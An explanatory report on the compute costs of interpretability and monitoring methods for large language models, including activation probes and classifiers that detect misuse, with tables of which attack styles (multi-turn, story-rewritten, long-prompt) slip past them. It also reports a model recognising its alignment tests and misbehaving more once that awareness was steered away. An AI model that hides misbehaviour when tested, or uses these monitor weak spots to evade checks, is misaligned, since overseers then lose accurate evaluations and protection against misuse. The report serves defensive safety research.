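# What interpretability methods cost in compute as models grow, and what that rules out

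## What an interpretability budget consists of

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers read the numbers the network computes along the way, or change some of them and see how the output changes. They hope to learn things that a language model's answers may not show, such as whether the model has detected that a prompt is a test. The lightest methods add less than a millionth to the compute needed to run the model, while the heaviest involve training additional networks on hundreds of trillions of recorded numbers. The methods also scale with different dimensions of the model (its width, its depth, the number of its parts), so their compute requirements grow at different rates as models get larger.

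### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length d. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream and d its width. Since layers add to the stream and don't overwrite it, a much later layer can still use a result from an early one.

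A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens through several heads, each with its own pattern of which earlier tokens to draw on and what to copy from them. The MLP handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector into hidden units, or neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result back to width d. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers have many small MLPs, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Such a model can have a huge number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) while using only a small fraction of them, its active parameters, on any one token.

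An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. A forward pass runs the model on an input. A backward pass starts from a final number, such as the error in predicting the next token, and works back through the layers to find how much a small change in each earlier number would have altered that final number. These sensitivities are called gradients. Training uses them to adjust the weights, and interpretability methods use them to estimate which activations mattered.

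### Two rules for compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. If N is the number of active parameters, running a model takes about 2N FLOP per token and training it takes about 6N. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives both rules, and *CWM* (2025), the report on an open-weight coding model, has a short derivation. A forward pass takes 2N because it uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as much, 4N, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer, which brings the total to 6N. An analyst who leaves the weights unchanged can in principle skip the weight gradients and needs only about 4N for a forward and a backward pass together, so a budget that assumes 6N is conservative.

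Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 is a convenient reference model because its weights are free to download and its dimensions are published. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) lists 1.04 trillion parameters, 32.6 billion of them active (the abstract and the sums below use 32 billion), with 61 layers, 64 attention heads per layer and d = 7,168. One layer has an ordinary MLP. Each of the other 60 has 384 routed experts, of which the router picks 8 per token, plus a shared expert that every token uses. Each expert has 2,048 neurons, so the routed experts have about 47 million neurons in total. Each expert also has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048, or 44 million weights, so the 384 × 60 routed experts hold 1.01 trillion weights, nearly all of the model's parameters.

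Running the reference model therefore takes 2 × 32 billion = 6.4e10 FLOP per token, where e10 means "times ten to the power of ten". Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 3.2e10 × 1.55e13 = 3e24 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 1.8e18 FLOP per hour at half its peak speed. At that rate, training would take about 1.7 million H100-hours, and one H100-hour is enough to run the model on about 28 million tokens. Half of peak is a fair assumption when the model processes existing text in bulk, but it is optimistic when the model generates text one token at a time, because the chip then spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

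Neither rule counts the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention, which involves no weights and grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives this work as 2 × layers × context length × d per token. At 4,096 tokens, the length Moonshot used for most of the training, this adds 3.6e9 FLOP per token for the reference model, or 6% of the 2N. It equals the 2N at about 73,000 tokens.

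The Kimi Team faced this problem when choosing the number of attention heads. At a length of 128,000 tokens, going from 64 heads to 128 would have raised the compute needed to run the model by 83%. Doubling the heads can at most double the part of the compute that depends on them, so that part must be around four fifths of the total at that length. An estimate from 2N alone is fine for studying short prompts, but it could be several times too low for long transcripts of an AI agent at work.

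### Four kinds of bill

Some interpretability work needs to be done only once per model. The main example is training a sparse dictionary, a network that splits activations into more readable pieces. The compute this takes grows with the model's width, the number of layers covered and the number of tokens of activations used in training. Analysts can reuse the dictionary for every later question, but only while the model stays the same, and developers replace models quickly. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) lists five Claude models that Anthropic has released since April 2026. A developer on that schedule has to train a new dictionary for each release, or at least check that the old one still fits.

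Other parts of the budget recur with each question. In activation patching, for example, a researcher swaps one activation for another and reruns the model to see whether the output changes. One rerun on a 1,000-token prompt takes 6.4e13 FLOP on the reference model, or about an eighth of a second on one H100. But a question may need thousands of reruns, an investigation may have thousands of questions, and both numbers multiply the 2N.

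The third part of the budget is the compute that interpretability tools add to every token the model processes in use. A probe that checks live traffic for signs of misuse runs for as long as the model is in service, so its total compute grows with the number of users and depends little on how much research anyone does. Suppose a company serves a trillion tokens a day with the reference model. Serving then uses as much compute as the original training in about 47 days, and an add-on that uses 1% of the compute of a forward pass adds up over a year to 8% of the training compute. An add-on that uses a millionth of a forward pass would be negligible.

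The last part of the budget is the time spent interpreting results. Many methods return a long list of candidates, such as directions in activation space that might stand for a concept, and a person or another AI model has to decide what each one represents. At a minute each, a million candidates would take roughly 17,000 hours, or eight years of one person's working time. The time needed depends on the length of the list, not the size of the model that produced it, and faster chips reduce it only to the extent that AI does the interpreting.

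### Memory, network and disk

FLOP counts leave out several constraints that can stop a project before compute does. The first is usually memory. The reference model computes with only 32 billion parameters on each token, but the chips have to hold all 1.04 trillion because the next token may go to different experts. At 2 bytes per weight, that is 2.1 TB. An H100 has 80 GB, so the weights alone fill 26 of them, and in practice the smallest convenient setup is four servers of eight chips. Even an experiment that takes one second of compute needs all 32 chips.

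Any method that uses gradients needs more memory. The Kimi Team reports that the parameters and a buffer for their gradients took up about 6 TB during training, spread over a group of 256 chips. The memory left on each chip was too small for the activations, which are the same data interpretability researchers want to keep. To save space, the engineers recomputed some activations when needed, compressed others to one byte per number, and moved the rest to the host computers' ordinary memory.

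Keeping them is expensive. Suppose an analyst wants the residual stream after one layer of the reference model for 40 billion tokens, at 2 bytes per number:

40 billion × 7,168 × 2 bytes ≈ 573 TB

The text itself, at roughly 4 bytes per token, would fit in 160 GB. Producing the activations takes 2.6e21 FLOP, or about 1,400 H100-hours. That is under two days on 32 chips and less than a thousandth of the training compute. Saving all 61 layers would require no more model compute, since a single forward pass produces them all, but it would increase the disk space needed to 35 petabytes (35,000 TB). Each of Moonshot's servers had eight network links with a combined capacity of 400 GB per second, so transferring that much data over one server's links would take about a day at full rate.

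Kimi K3, a newer model from the same company, illustrates how unevenly these costs grow. Its weights came out in July 2026, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight release up to that time. The comparison below uses the dimensions in its model card, *Kimi K3*.

| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 2.7 |
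| Memory for weights at 2 bytes each | 2.1 TB | 5.6 TB | 2.7 |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 104 billion | 3.3 |
| FLOP to run one token (2N) | 6.4e10 | 2.1e11 | 3.3 |
| Layers | 61 | 93 | 1.5 |
| Width d | 7,168 | 7,168 | 1 |
| Activations of one layer, 40 billion tokens | 573 TB | 573 TB | 1 |
| Activations of all layers, 40 billion tokens | 35 PB | 53 PB | 1.5 |

So an analyst who moves from K2 to K3 needs over three times as much compute to run the model but no extra space to store a layer. K3 also departs from a plain residual stream. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, its layers can read from the residual streams of earlier layers through an attention score, a route for information that K2 lacks.

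### Absolute cost and share of training

Two sensible measures of whether an analysis is affordable are the total chip-hours or dollars it requires and its compute as a share of the compute used to train the model. They can give opposite answers. The total determines whether a university group or a small institute can do the work at all. The share matters to a developer who has just paid to train a model and can more easily find another 1% to examine it than another 50%.

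An analysis that uses 3e22 FLOP, or 1% of the reference model's training compute, takes about 17,000 H100-hours. At an assumed round price of $3 per H100-hour, it costs about $50,000, which many outside groups could raise. For a model trained with 5e26 FLOP, an analysis that uses 1% of the training compute takes 5e24 FLOP, more than the reference model's entire training run, and costs more than $8 million.

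Model size also affects the absolute compute but not the share of training compute. Running a model with N parameters over T tokens takes 2NT FLOPs, which grows in proportion to N. Training it on D tokens takes 6ND, so the share is T/(3D), regardless of N. Collecting activations on 40 billion tokens therefore takes 0.09% of training compute for any model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

Even large sums are small relative to the big developers' budgets. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour. At $3 per H100-hour, training the reference model in full would cost around $5 million, slightly more than one hour of that spending.

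It is harder to say how much of such a budget could go to interpretability. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports one of these figures, that safety work took about 6% of the compute for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, 2026. Interpretability has to share that 6% with all other safety work. Multiplying it by the $10 billion would give far too high a figure if, as seems likely, much of the spending goes to serving customers.

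The largest closed models were trained with far more compute than the reference model, though how much more is uncertain. The research group Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP, or about 170 times the reference model's compute. Epoch also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the gap amounts to a little over three years of growth.

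Other leading models may be much closer to the reference model in training compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, many considerably less, as 机器之心 reports. That is less than about 33 times the reference model's compute. The figure includes training after pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. Vladimir Nesov, replying there, points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most", and works through a hypothetical case in which Fable 5.0 took 3e26 FLOP.

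According to 机器之心's account of *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer argues that better algorithms now drive most of the gains in capability, so total training compute has become a poor guide to how strong a model is. If he is right, interpretability's share of training compute will drift. An analysis whose compute depends on a model's width and a fixed number of tokens needs the same amount when the developer learns to train that model with less, so its share of training compute rises.

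All of these figures for closed models are uncertain. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30, that half of the models in the data have no estimate, and that the developers of the leading models have reported no figures for them. With a 30-fold error in either direction, Grok 4's true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 5,000 times the reference model's. An outsider can work out an analysis's compute as a share of Kimi K2's training compute in a few lines of arithmetic, but would have to guess the training compute to do the same for Claude Fable 5.2.

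## Probing and steering

Probing and steering use the least compute of any interpretability methods, so little that uncertainty about a model's training compute hardly matters for them. A probe is a small classifier that scores a model's activations for one property, such as whether the user wants help with a cyberattack. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behavior.

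### A linear probe, step by step

A linear probe multiplies each of the d numbers in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability. Suppose an analyst trains one on the reference model with 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, labelled by whether they have the property the probe should detect. Running the model on them takes 10 million tokens × 6.4e10 FLOP per token = 6.4e17 FLOP. That is about 21 minutes of computation on one H100, or roughly $1, and the 32 chips that hold the model would finish it in 40 seconds.

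Next the analyst saves the activations. Storing one layer's activations for every token takes 143 GB (10 million × 7,168 × 2 bytes). Many simple probes need only one vector per conversation, either the average over its tokens or the activation at the last token, which reduces the total to 143 MB.

Logistic regression finds the weights by repeatedly scoring the examples, measuring the error and adjusting the weights. Each pass takes about 4d FLOP per vector, half for the score and half for the gradient. A thousand passes over 10,000 vectors take 2.9e11 FLOP, less than the reference model uses on five tokens.

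The best layer is often somewhere in the middle, but the analyst has to test to find it. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by five-fold cross-validation. For each layer, they trained a probe on four fifths of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every fifth had been used for testing. On the reference model this would take 305 fits, which need no further forward passes and together use about as much compute as running the model on one 1,400-token prompt.

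Actual costs are consistent with this. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 GB of data and activations for less than $10 a month and trained each probe in at most two hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. They spent about $7,000 on compute for the whole project, but that includes failed experiments and fine-tuning the language models they compared the probes with.

Running the probe takes 2d = 14,336 FLOP per token, about 4.5 million times less than the forward pass that produces the activation. Probing every layer takes 61 times as much, still about 73,000 times less than the forward pass. If a company serves a trillion tokens a day with the reference model, the single-layer probe adds about 30 seconds on one H100 to a daily total of around 36,000 H100-hours.

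A probe reads only the residual stream, so the compute it needs grows with the stream's width, d, regardless of how many weights the model used to produce that vector. Kimi K3 is as wide as K2, so a single-layer probe takes the same compute on both. An all-layer probe takes 50% more on K3 because K3 has more layers.

The FLOP count leaves out the work of copying activations to wherever the probe runs. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that capturing one layer caused no measurable delay when the model handled a single request, and a 0.067% delay when it handled eight at once. The 0.067% delay is roughly a thousand times what the probe's arithmetic alone would suggest, but it is still too small to matter.

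Software has been more of an obstacle. Most tools for reading activations come from offline research and don't run inside the serving engines that handle live traffic, such as vLLM. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs inside them. A probe can run in line, where it can stop a response before the next token, or alongside, where it adds no delay but may flag a problem late. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 detectors at once on one engine, using selected features from a sparse dictionary, and kept 97–98% of normal throughput.

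### Labels and test data

If an expert takes three minutes to label a conversation and charges $100 an hour, 10,000 labels cost $50,000, while running the model costs $1. AI labelling is far cheaper, and McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to both write and label their training examples. They acknowledge that the probe may learn GPT-4o's labelling patterns rather than the property itself, though they found substantial agreement when they checked against human labels.

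Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how many labels a probe needs. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, with between 32 and a million labels each. Their measure of error is 1 minus the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores lower than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. For all-layer probes that judge whether a statement is true, on the Qwen2.5 models, the error with D labels is approximately

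E = F + (0.5 − F) × H / (D + H), where F = 0.15 × N^−0.22 and H = 3,400 / √N

with N the model's parameters in billions. F is the floor that no number of labels gets below, and H is the number of labels that takes the probe halfway there from guessing. Both fall as the model grows, so bigger models make for better probes with less data. When Wu and Wei fitted H separately for each model, it was 8,200 for the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) and 240 for the largest (72 billion). The formula gives 4,800 and 400, so it is only good to within a factor of two or so.

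Extending the formula to the reference model is speculative, partly because Wu and Wei's models were all dense, meaning they use every parameter on every token. With the reference model's 32 billion active parameters, H is about 600 and the floor is about 0.07. With all 1.04 trillion parameters, H is about 105 and the floor is about 0.03. Getting 95% of the way to the floor takes 19 × H labels, or roughly 2,000 to 11,000 depending on which parameter count is used. The constants vary by model family and task, but planning for thousands of labels seems reasonable for a hard distinction.

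Easy distinctions need far fewer labels, but a probe that learns from so few may be relying on surface wording. On several publicly available safety datasets, Wu and Wei's probes came close to a perfect score with only 32 labels, because the words alone are enough to predict the label. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar problem in their own probe, which classed a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes until they deleted the word "emergency".

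Test data can run short even when training data doesn't. A monitor on live traffic must have a very low false-alarm rate, which takes many harmless examples to measure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, an analyst needs about 3,000 harmless examples with no false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports a case in which a threshold set with 100 harmless examples was meant to keep false alarms under 10% but produced 18.7% on the test set. With only 23 examples, the statistical procedure could not set a threshold.

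A new model needs a new probe because its activations differ. If the labels describe what is in the conversation, the text and labels can be reused, and the developer only has to run the forward passes and fit the probe. If the labels describe how a particular model behaves, such as whether it was lying, someone has to collect them again.

### Long conversations and costlier probes

If a linear probe averages over tokens, one harmful request in a million tokens of computer code barely changes the average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind encountered this problem when preparing probes for its Gemini models. The team trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 3,175 short examples and activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. On prompts that hid an attack in long stretches of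 code, the averaging linear probe missed 99% of attacks.

Attention probes are the usual upgrade. They compute a value and a weight for each token and take the weighted average of the values, so the probe can learn which tokens should count most. In DeepMind's version, a small network first reduces each activation to 100 numbers, and ten heads each compute a value and a weight from those. At the reference model's width, this takes about 1.5 million FLOP per token, which is a hundred times as much as a linear probe and 1/44,000 of a forward pass. The compute per token doesn't grow with the length of the text, because each head only needs to update two running sums.

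The plain attention probe still missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts. DeepMind reduced the misses to 1.3% by training on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive, mainly because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. (At the reference model's width, a single million-token prompt yields 14 GB of activations per layer.) DeepMind also tried taking the weighted average over windows of ten tokens and keeping the highest, which reduced the misses to 3% with only short training examples.

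In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI trained a 350,000-parameter probe on over a million labelled pieces of AI agents' transcripts. The probe runs on the company's Beam-501B-A23B model and carries a memory from token to token. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts in the validation data, it detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces, while Kimi K3, reading the text as a monitor, detected 72.7%. The probe had the advantage of training on this kind of data.

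Serving speed fell by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but this understates the cost because the probe had a GPU to itself. If a copy of the model runs on eight GPUs, adding a ninth for the probe raises the hardware bill by an eighth, unless several copies share it.

Some recent language models include a small extra module that guesses several tokens ahead to speed up generation. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) turned this module into a classifier by training a short sequence of vectors to append to the text. The classifier matched or beat dedicated safety classifiers with 8 billion parameters at judging whether prompts in many languages are safe.

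### Savings and losses against a separate classifier

Without probes, a developer that wants to monitor traffic has to run a second language model over it. Anthropic did this with its first Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

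The company's researchers then looked for ways to reuse what the main model had already computed. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors for bioweapons requests on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. A linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. A retrained copy of the model's last layer did slightly better than a separate classifier that adds 25% to the compute. One layer of the reference model takes 1/61 of the compute of a forward pass, or 1.6%, so retraining the last layer could also save most of the compute that a separate classifier adds. The test attacks came from people attacking other classifiers, so the results may overstate how well the probes work.

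Anthropic's later system combines the two approaches, with a probe on all traffic and a separate classifier for whatever the probe finds suspicious. If f is the share of traffic that goes on to the second stage, the cost is

cost of probe + f × cost of classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran this system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. The all-layer probe sent 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier. On the reference model, with a classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the model itself, that would add an average of 1.4% to the compute of each forward pass. The probe itself would account for a thousandth of that increase. At a trillion tokens a day, the 1.4% would add up over a year to 11% of the training compute. Lowering f would therefore save far more compute than shrinking the probe.

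The Anthropic system used about 40 times less compute than running a classifier on every exchange, and it would have refused 0.05% of requests. Paid attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the system that used more compute, but these counts are too small to show a difference in robustness. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

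DeepMind's results show the losses in more detail. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier, with the ten-token-window probe and the averaging linear probe.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Window probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
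| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Attacks that an AI rewrote as stories missed | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Weighted error | 2.0% | 2.6% | 6.2% |

The window probe uses less than one ten-thousandth of the compute Flash does and performs about as well on direct attacks. It misses about twice as many of the attacks that build up over several turns or hide in a story, which a determined attacker would try. The linear probe's column probably understates how well a linear probe can do, because Kramár and colleagues tuned their training for larger probes. On other data, their linear probe did much worse than an earlier group's logistic regression.

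A cascade that sends uncertain cases to Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. Google has since deployed probes of this sort on Gemini.

McKenzie and colleagues report a similar trade-off in detecting high-stakes conversations, where a mistake could do serious harm. Their probe used about a million times less compute than medium-sized language-model monitors and was about as accurate overall. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. Neither would be adequate as the only safeguard, but the probe can use a much looser threshold as a first filter, because a false alarm then leads only to a second check. As few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably.

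### Steering and the cost of the sweep

To build a steering vector, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, for instance whether the text makes it obvious that the model is taking a test. They run the model on both prompts in each pair, average the activations for each set of prompts, and subtract one average from the other. With 200 pairs and 100 tokens per prompt, this takes about five seconds on one H100 for the reference model, and the same passes yield a vector for every layer. Applying the vector takes 7,168 additions per token, half as many operations as a linear probe.

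Most of the compute in steering goes into finding a layer and strength that work. Adding the vector too weakly does nothing, adding it too strongly can turn the output into gibberish, and the useful range differs from layer to layer. Steering changes everything the model computes afterwards, so each combination of layer and strength needs its own generated answers and a judge, usually another language model, to grade them. Probing only reads activations, so one pass is enough to compare all the layers.

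Take a sweep over 20 layers and 5 strengths, with 200 answers of 500 tokens at each setting:

20 × 5 × 200 × 500 = 10 million tokens

10 million × 6.4e10 = 6.4e17 FLOP

That is 250 times the compute for building the vector. If the judge is as large as the reference model and reads 1,000 tokens per answer (the question, the grading instructions and the answer itself), it adds twice that amount. The total is 1.9e18 FLOP, or about 1.1 H100-hours. More realistically, the chips run at a tenth of that speed while generating, so the sweep takes about 4 H100-hours and costs about $13.

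A steering sweep gets expensive when the behaviour only appears in long tasks. With agent transcripts of 50,000 tokens instead of the 500-token answers, the same sweep needs a billion generated tokens. On the same assumptions, that takes roughly 400 H100-hours, or $1,200, per vector, before counting the extra attention compute for long texts. Testing a hundred vectors on agent tasks would cost over $100,000.

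Cutting the number of answers per setting makes the results noisy. If a steered model misbehaves 8% of the time, 200 answers will contain about 16 cases, give or take 4. Twenty answers will typically contain one or two, and quite often none. A sensible compromise is to try all 100 settings with 20 answers each, which is enough to discard those that produce gibberish, and then run 200 answers on each of the ten most promising. This takes 4,000 answers, a fifth of the full sweep. The best-scoring setting then needs a test on fresh prompts, since the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is.

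*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Anthropic used steering in its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. That figure may be too low, because the vector only partly removed the awareness. It could also be too high, because any large disturbance to the activations can make a model behave oddly. The natural check for this is to repeat the tests with an unrelated vector of the same length, which doubles the amount of text to generate.

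Probing and steering are probably the most useful ways to apply interpretability to a frontier model for the compute they need. The DeepMind team advises starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and probing, and trying something more complex only after those fail.

Neither probing nor steering can find a property that nobody has thought to label. Anthropic's researchers had to suspect that Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests before they could build a vector for it. McKenzie and colleagues make the same point about monitoring, where developers have to choose the concepts in advance and may overlook an important one. Running more probes would have limited benefit. A thousand single-layer probes on the reference model would together use about 1/4,500 of the compute of a forward pass, but at 10,000 labels each they would need ten million labels, and someone would first have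 to think of the thousand properties.

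## Patching and attribution patching: finding the components behind a behaviour

Activation patching directly tests which parts of a model put information into the residual stream and whether the model uses it. A probe can only detect that the information is there. Because patching tests one component at a time, its compute grows with the number of components, so researchers have put a lot of work into estimating the results instead of measuring them.

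### One pair of prompts

Given the prompt "When Maria and Tom reached the station, Tom handed the ticket to", a decent language model continues with "Maria". To find the parts responsible, a researcher writes a corrupted prompt in which Peter hands over the ticket, so that Maria and Tom are equally plausible. Researchers usually measure this behaviour by the logit difference, which here is the model's raw score for "Maria" minus its raw score for "Tom".

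The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the clean prompt and records the logit difference. They then rerun the clean prompt, replacing one attention head's output with the saved one. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, the head matters. If nothing changes, either the head is irrelevant or other heads compensate for its loss. Testing each further component takes another run.

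The reference model has 64 × 61 = 3,904 heads, 384 × 60 = 23,040 routed experts, 60 shared experts and one ordinary MLP, or 27,005 components in all. On a 1,000-token prompt, patching each one once takes

27,005 × 6.4e13 = 1.7e18 FLOP

That is just under one H100-hour, or about $3. Restarting each run from the patched layer roughly halves this, since the patch can't affect earlier layers.

Even in 2023, compute was less of an obstacle than explaining the components that patching found. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) applied patching to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. One run of Chinchilla on a 500-token question takes about as much compute as one run of the reference model on 1,000 tokens. The researchers studied how the model picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question once it knows the right answer. Patching helped to identify a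 small set of heads and MLPs that produce the letter. Some of the heads seemed to represent a position in a list ("the Nth item"), but this explanation held only partly when the researchers replaced the usual answer labels with random ones.

### Testing every connection

Knowing which components matter still leaves open how they feed into one another. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. Each component can influence every later one through the residual stream, so the number of connections grows with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, has only 156 heads and MLPs but 32,491 connections. (This counts the three inputs of each head, its query, key and value, separately.)

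Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). It starts at the output and works backwards. At each component, it replaces the value carried by each incoming connection, one at a time, with the value from the corrupted prompt, and compares the model's predictions with the original ones. If the predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

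One of the test behaviours was completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less reliable on other behaviours, and its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and, in one case, on the order in which it visited the components. Researchers also have to choose the threshold, and trying five values takes five full searches.

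The reference model has up to 27,005² / 2 = 3.6e8 connections, even with one input per head. The table compares the cost of patching at different levels of detail for one 1,000-token prompt, at $3 per H100-hour.

| What the analyst patches | Runs | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each head and expert | 27,005 | 1.7e18 | 1 | $3 |
| Each head and active expert, at each token | 4.4 million | 2.8e20 | 160 | $470 |
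| Each neuron in the routed experts | 47 million | 3.0e21 | 1,700 | $5,000 |
| Each connection | 360 million | 2.3e22 | 13,000 | $39,000 |

For a single prompt, the last row is 0.8% of the reference model's training compute. Researchers normally average over dozens or hundreds of prompts, because a component can matter on a single prompt by chance. With 100 prompts, the first row costs only $300, but the last costs nearly $4 million.

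### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching replaces the reruns with a gradient. Let M be the logit difference, a the component's activation on the clean prompt and a + δ its activation on the corrupted one. Patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a). For a small change, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

where ∇M(a) is the gradient of M at a. To get the estimate, the analyst multiplies each number in the gradient by the change in the corresponding number of the activation and adds up the products.

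The saving comes from the fact that all components share the same three runs. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives every a, a forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every δ, and a backward pass gives every gradient. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, gives the same count of two forward passes and one backward pass. On the reference model, this takes at most 8N FLOP per token:

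8 × 3.2e10 × 1,000 = 2.6e14 FLOP

That is half a second on one H100, and 6,800 times less than patching each component once.

Connections between components can be scored the same way. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input, then keeps the connections with the largest scores. About 4,445 components are active on each token of the reference model, which makes roughly 10 million pairs. With that many pairs, the multiplications are no longer negligible. Scoring every pair over 1,000 tokens takes about 1.4e14 FLOP, which is still around 60 million times less than testing every connection. Attribution graphs, which trace influence between the latents of trained dictionaries, use similar gradient calculations.

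EAP doesn't work with ACDC's usual measure of behaviour, the KL divergence. This measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. Before any patch it is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and EAP gives every connection a score of zero. The logit difference doesn't have this problem.

A gradient taken at one point can also be misleading when the corrupted prompt changes a lot. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the gradient over m points between the two prompts. If z and z′ are the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of the clean and corrupted prompts, and a connection carries e on the clean prompt and e′ on the corrupted one, its score is

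(e′ − e) · (1/m) × Σ ∇M(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), summed over k = 1 to m

where each gradient is with respect to what the connection carries. Each point needs a forward and a backward pass, however many connections there are. With m = 20, the passes take about 4e15 FLOP on the reference model, or 8 seconds on one H100.

*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) reports that finding a circuit for one prompt in GPT-2 Large on an Nvidia A100 took about 18,000 seconds with ACDC and under 10 seconds with EAP or EAP-IG. By the counting rule used for GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large has about 811,000 connections, so ACDC took about 22 milliseconds per connection, which is plausible for the two forward passes each one needs. The gap between the methods widens as models grow because the number of runs ACDC needs increases with the number of connections.

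### Gradients on a model spread over many chips

Attribution patching saves compute but needs more memory. The reference model's weights leave about 480 GB free on its 32 chips. A forward pass can discard each layer's intermediate results as it goes, whereas a backward pass needs them again. If each layer keeps about 20 vectors of width d per token (a rough assumption), a 1,000-token prompt takes

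20 × 7,168 × 2 bytes × 61 × 1,000 ≈ 17 GB

So the spare memory can hold about 27 such prompts at once, but not one 50,000-token agent transcript, which needs nearly 900 GB. Keeping only the residual stream between layers and recomputing the rest reduces this to 44 GB plus the working memory for one layer, but requires another forward pass.

The analyst also has to stop the software from computing gradients for the weights, which training software does by default. At 2 bytes each, these gradients would take another 2.1 TB, and the job would need at least seven servers instead of four.

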